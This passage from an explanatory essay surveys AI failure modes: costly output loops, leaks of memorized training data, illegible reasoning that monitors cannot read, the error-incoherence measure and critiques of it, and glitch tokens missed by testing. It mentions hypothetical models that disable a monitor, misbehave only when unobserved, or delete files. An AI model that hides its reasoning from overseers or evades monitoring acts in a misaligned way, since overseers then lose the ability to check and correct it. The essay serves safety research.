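In the transcription tests by Cardoso and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B looped on 5.65 percent of documents. If a normal transcription takes 500 tokens and a loop runs to a limit of 8,000, loops would use about 49 percent of the tokens. At the 0.2 percent rate of the company's best model, they would use about 3 percent.

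The lengths in this example are invented, but they show why a small loop rate can matter to whoever pays for the hardware. Lowering the output limit reduces the cost, but it works less well for reasoning models, which need long outputs for hard problems. Loops also occupy machines that could be serving other people, and the 2026 survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* treats excessive output as a security problem. For the users it affected, Grok's gibberish in August 2026 amounted to an outage. These losses are real, but operators can measure and limit them.

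Leaks of training data are harder to limit. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that a chat model that diverges from its usual style of reply can release text it memorized in training. The drift that Yona and colleagues traced to the attention sink is one way this can begin. A model can cause this harm without any goal, just by drifting from the request, and the amount of harm depends on what it memorized. Leaking a private telephone number does more harm than leaking an encyclopedia article, which does very little.

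Divergence does not always leak training text. Ivgi and colleagues found no leaks in the settings they studied, where models mostly repeated themselves or invented answers. Their questions were not designed to extract memorized text, so the finding is better evidence about ordinary use than about what a determined attacker could get.

### Text that a monitor cannot read

Developers increasingly rely on a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing, and unreadable reasoning undermines that check. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose found that many reasoning models wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave clear answers.

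Unreadable passages in a model's reasoning may still serve a purpose. When Jose made models rely on only the readable parts of their reasoning, their accuracy fell, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped them reach correct answers. But repeated attempts at the same question showed no link between readability and accuracy. Some of the text may be a useful shorthand and some of it a leftover of training. Either way, a monitor cannot rule out that the passage contains a plan.

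Failures can also become harder to see as models improve. Stronger models tend to invent plausible answers where weaker ones repeat themselves. For an agent with tools, inventing may be worse, because an agent that invents a folder name goes on to the next step, while one that loops usually gets nothing done and somebody notices.

Training against visible distress raises a similar concern. Soligo and colleagues warn that removing expressions of distress without addressing their causes might not be enough in more capable models. In Gemma, they found that the training also reduced internal signs of negative emotion. Dhoot and colleagues give training that only stops a model from putting frustration into words as an example of bad training. If the model still tended to delete files, people would no longer see the frustration that could have warned them.

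### Whether failures become more incoherent

If future systems mostly fail in incoherent ways, accidents will deserve more attention than hostile plans. Hägele and colleagues designed their split between bias and variance to address this question. Their main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

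where both sums run over all the questions in a test. A value of 0 means that every error is consistent from one attempt to the next, and a value of 1 means that none is.

The next table uses squared error to apply the measure to invented answers to one four-option question. Hägele and colleagues mainly used another error measure but report similar results with squared error.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
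|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Always wrong, spread evenly over the three wrong answers | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Right half the time, otherwise spread evenly over the wrong answers | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Right 99 times in 100, otherwise the same wrong answer | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. To test this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were noticeably less consistent, although both halves were about equally accurate. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A short argument may be able to support only one answer to a question while long arguments can support several, in which case the pattern would come from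 the question.

The results on model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy. The result was clearer in the small networks that imitated a search procedure, where bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

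Averaging *E* independent attempts divides the variance, the inconsistent part of the error, by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. Ten attempts by the model in the table's third row would cut its variance from 0.67 to 0.067 and its error-incoherence from 67 to 17 percent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect on exam questions with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. They also note that averaging offers an agent little protection, because actions in the world, such as deleting files, often cannot be undone.

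Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They conclude that researchers should focus relatively more on badly specified training objectives. In a blog post they put the claim more strongly, describing failures as "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer.

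### Replies to the prediction

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objects first to the word "incoherence". A model can score high on the measure simply because its bias is tiny, so a high score doesn't show that its errors are harmless. In the last row of the table, for example, the model takes one particular wrong action once in 100 attempts, and its error-incoherence is 99 percent. If that action were an attempt to disable a monitor, calling the failure an accident would be a serious mistake. A system that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it could produce the same numbers.

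The post also disputes the results on size, arguing that in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or improved as models grew. Larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors in four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent errors in the hardest. The small networks in the search experiment are weak evidence too, because their consistent errors came from a lack of ability, and nobody would say they had wrong goals.

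Another dispute is over a mathematical argument by Hägele and colleagues. They write that systems which optimize a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all dynamical systems, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort. The post responds with a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 observes that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produced them. This is a good reply because training is a directed search, so a property's rarity among all possible systems is weak evidence of how hard it is to reach.

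One of the researchers accepted part of the criticism in a reply under the post. The researcher proposed a narrower description, "cross-sample error-consistency", and agreed that some of the writing overstates what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. The conference abstract by Hägele and colleagues uses the term "incoherence", while the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". The current abstract still contains the prediction about industrial accidents.

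These objections do not overturn the link between long reasoning and inconsistent errors in the models tested. There is weaker evidence for extending this finding to the failures of much more capable systems. The experiments also do not directly address loops or word salad, because they mostly score final answers to exam questions and the results of programming tasks.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, accepts the main finding but argues that inconsistent errors have several causes with different remedies:

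- The model read the important information, but it lost influence over thousands of later tokens. Repeating the information just before the decision should then prevent the error.
- The model never looked for the information. An explicit opportunity to ask for more should help.
- The model had the information and still chose badly. Neither remedy would work, and the fault would lie in the values it learned.

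The post predicts that lost information accounts for most of the inconsistency, but it reports no test. The speech models that broke down after losing an early memory entry provide some support for the idea, and their failure is closer to degenerate text.

Contrary to the usual ranking, this post treats incoherence as the most pressing safety problem, because companies are giving unreliable agents wide access long before any system is capable of a hostile plan, and many small failures could add up. It mentions outages at Amazon's cloud service but doesn't show that an AI error caused them. The reasoning is sound in that frequent small harms can outweigh a rare large one, but only measured accident rates could show whether they do.

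### Glitch tokens as a warning about testing

Glitch tokens have done little direct damage. They matter for safety mainly because people found them by accident, while working on something else, after companies had tested GPT-3 and put it on sale. If testing can miss a word that makes a model insult its user, it might also miss other rare inputs that set off worse behavior.

Testing can miss failures that would still occur many times a day in use. If testers try *n* random prompts and see no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 0.03 percent, so a service with 100 million requests a day could produce up to 30,000 failures a day. This estimate assumes that the test prompts resemble real requests, and few testers would have thought to include a glitch token such as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

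The usual reply is that glitch tokens are known to result from a lack of training, and that nothing suggests they hide a capacity for harm. Knowing the cause also let Land and Bartolo find most of OLMo's under-trained tokens by testing only a small part of the vocabulary. On this view, the episode is encouraging because researchers explained a strange failure and then learned to find it in advance.

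The reply is convincing for under-trained single tokens. It doesn't extend to everything a user might type, because researchers can check every token in a vocabulary but not every combination. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens form about 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 127 trillion triples. Yona and colleagues found that the ordinary-looking pair "Sch Com" disturbed the first layer of Llama 2, and they could predict this only because they understood that layer in detail. Researchers can search for the inputs that trigger a failure when they know its mechanism, but a long series of normal answers to normal questions is weak evidence that no unexplained failures exist.
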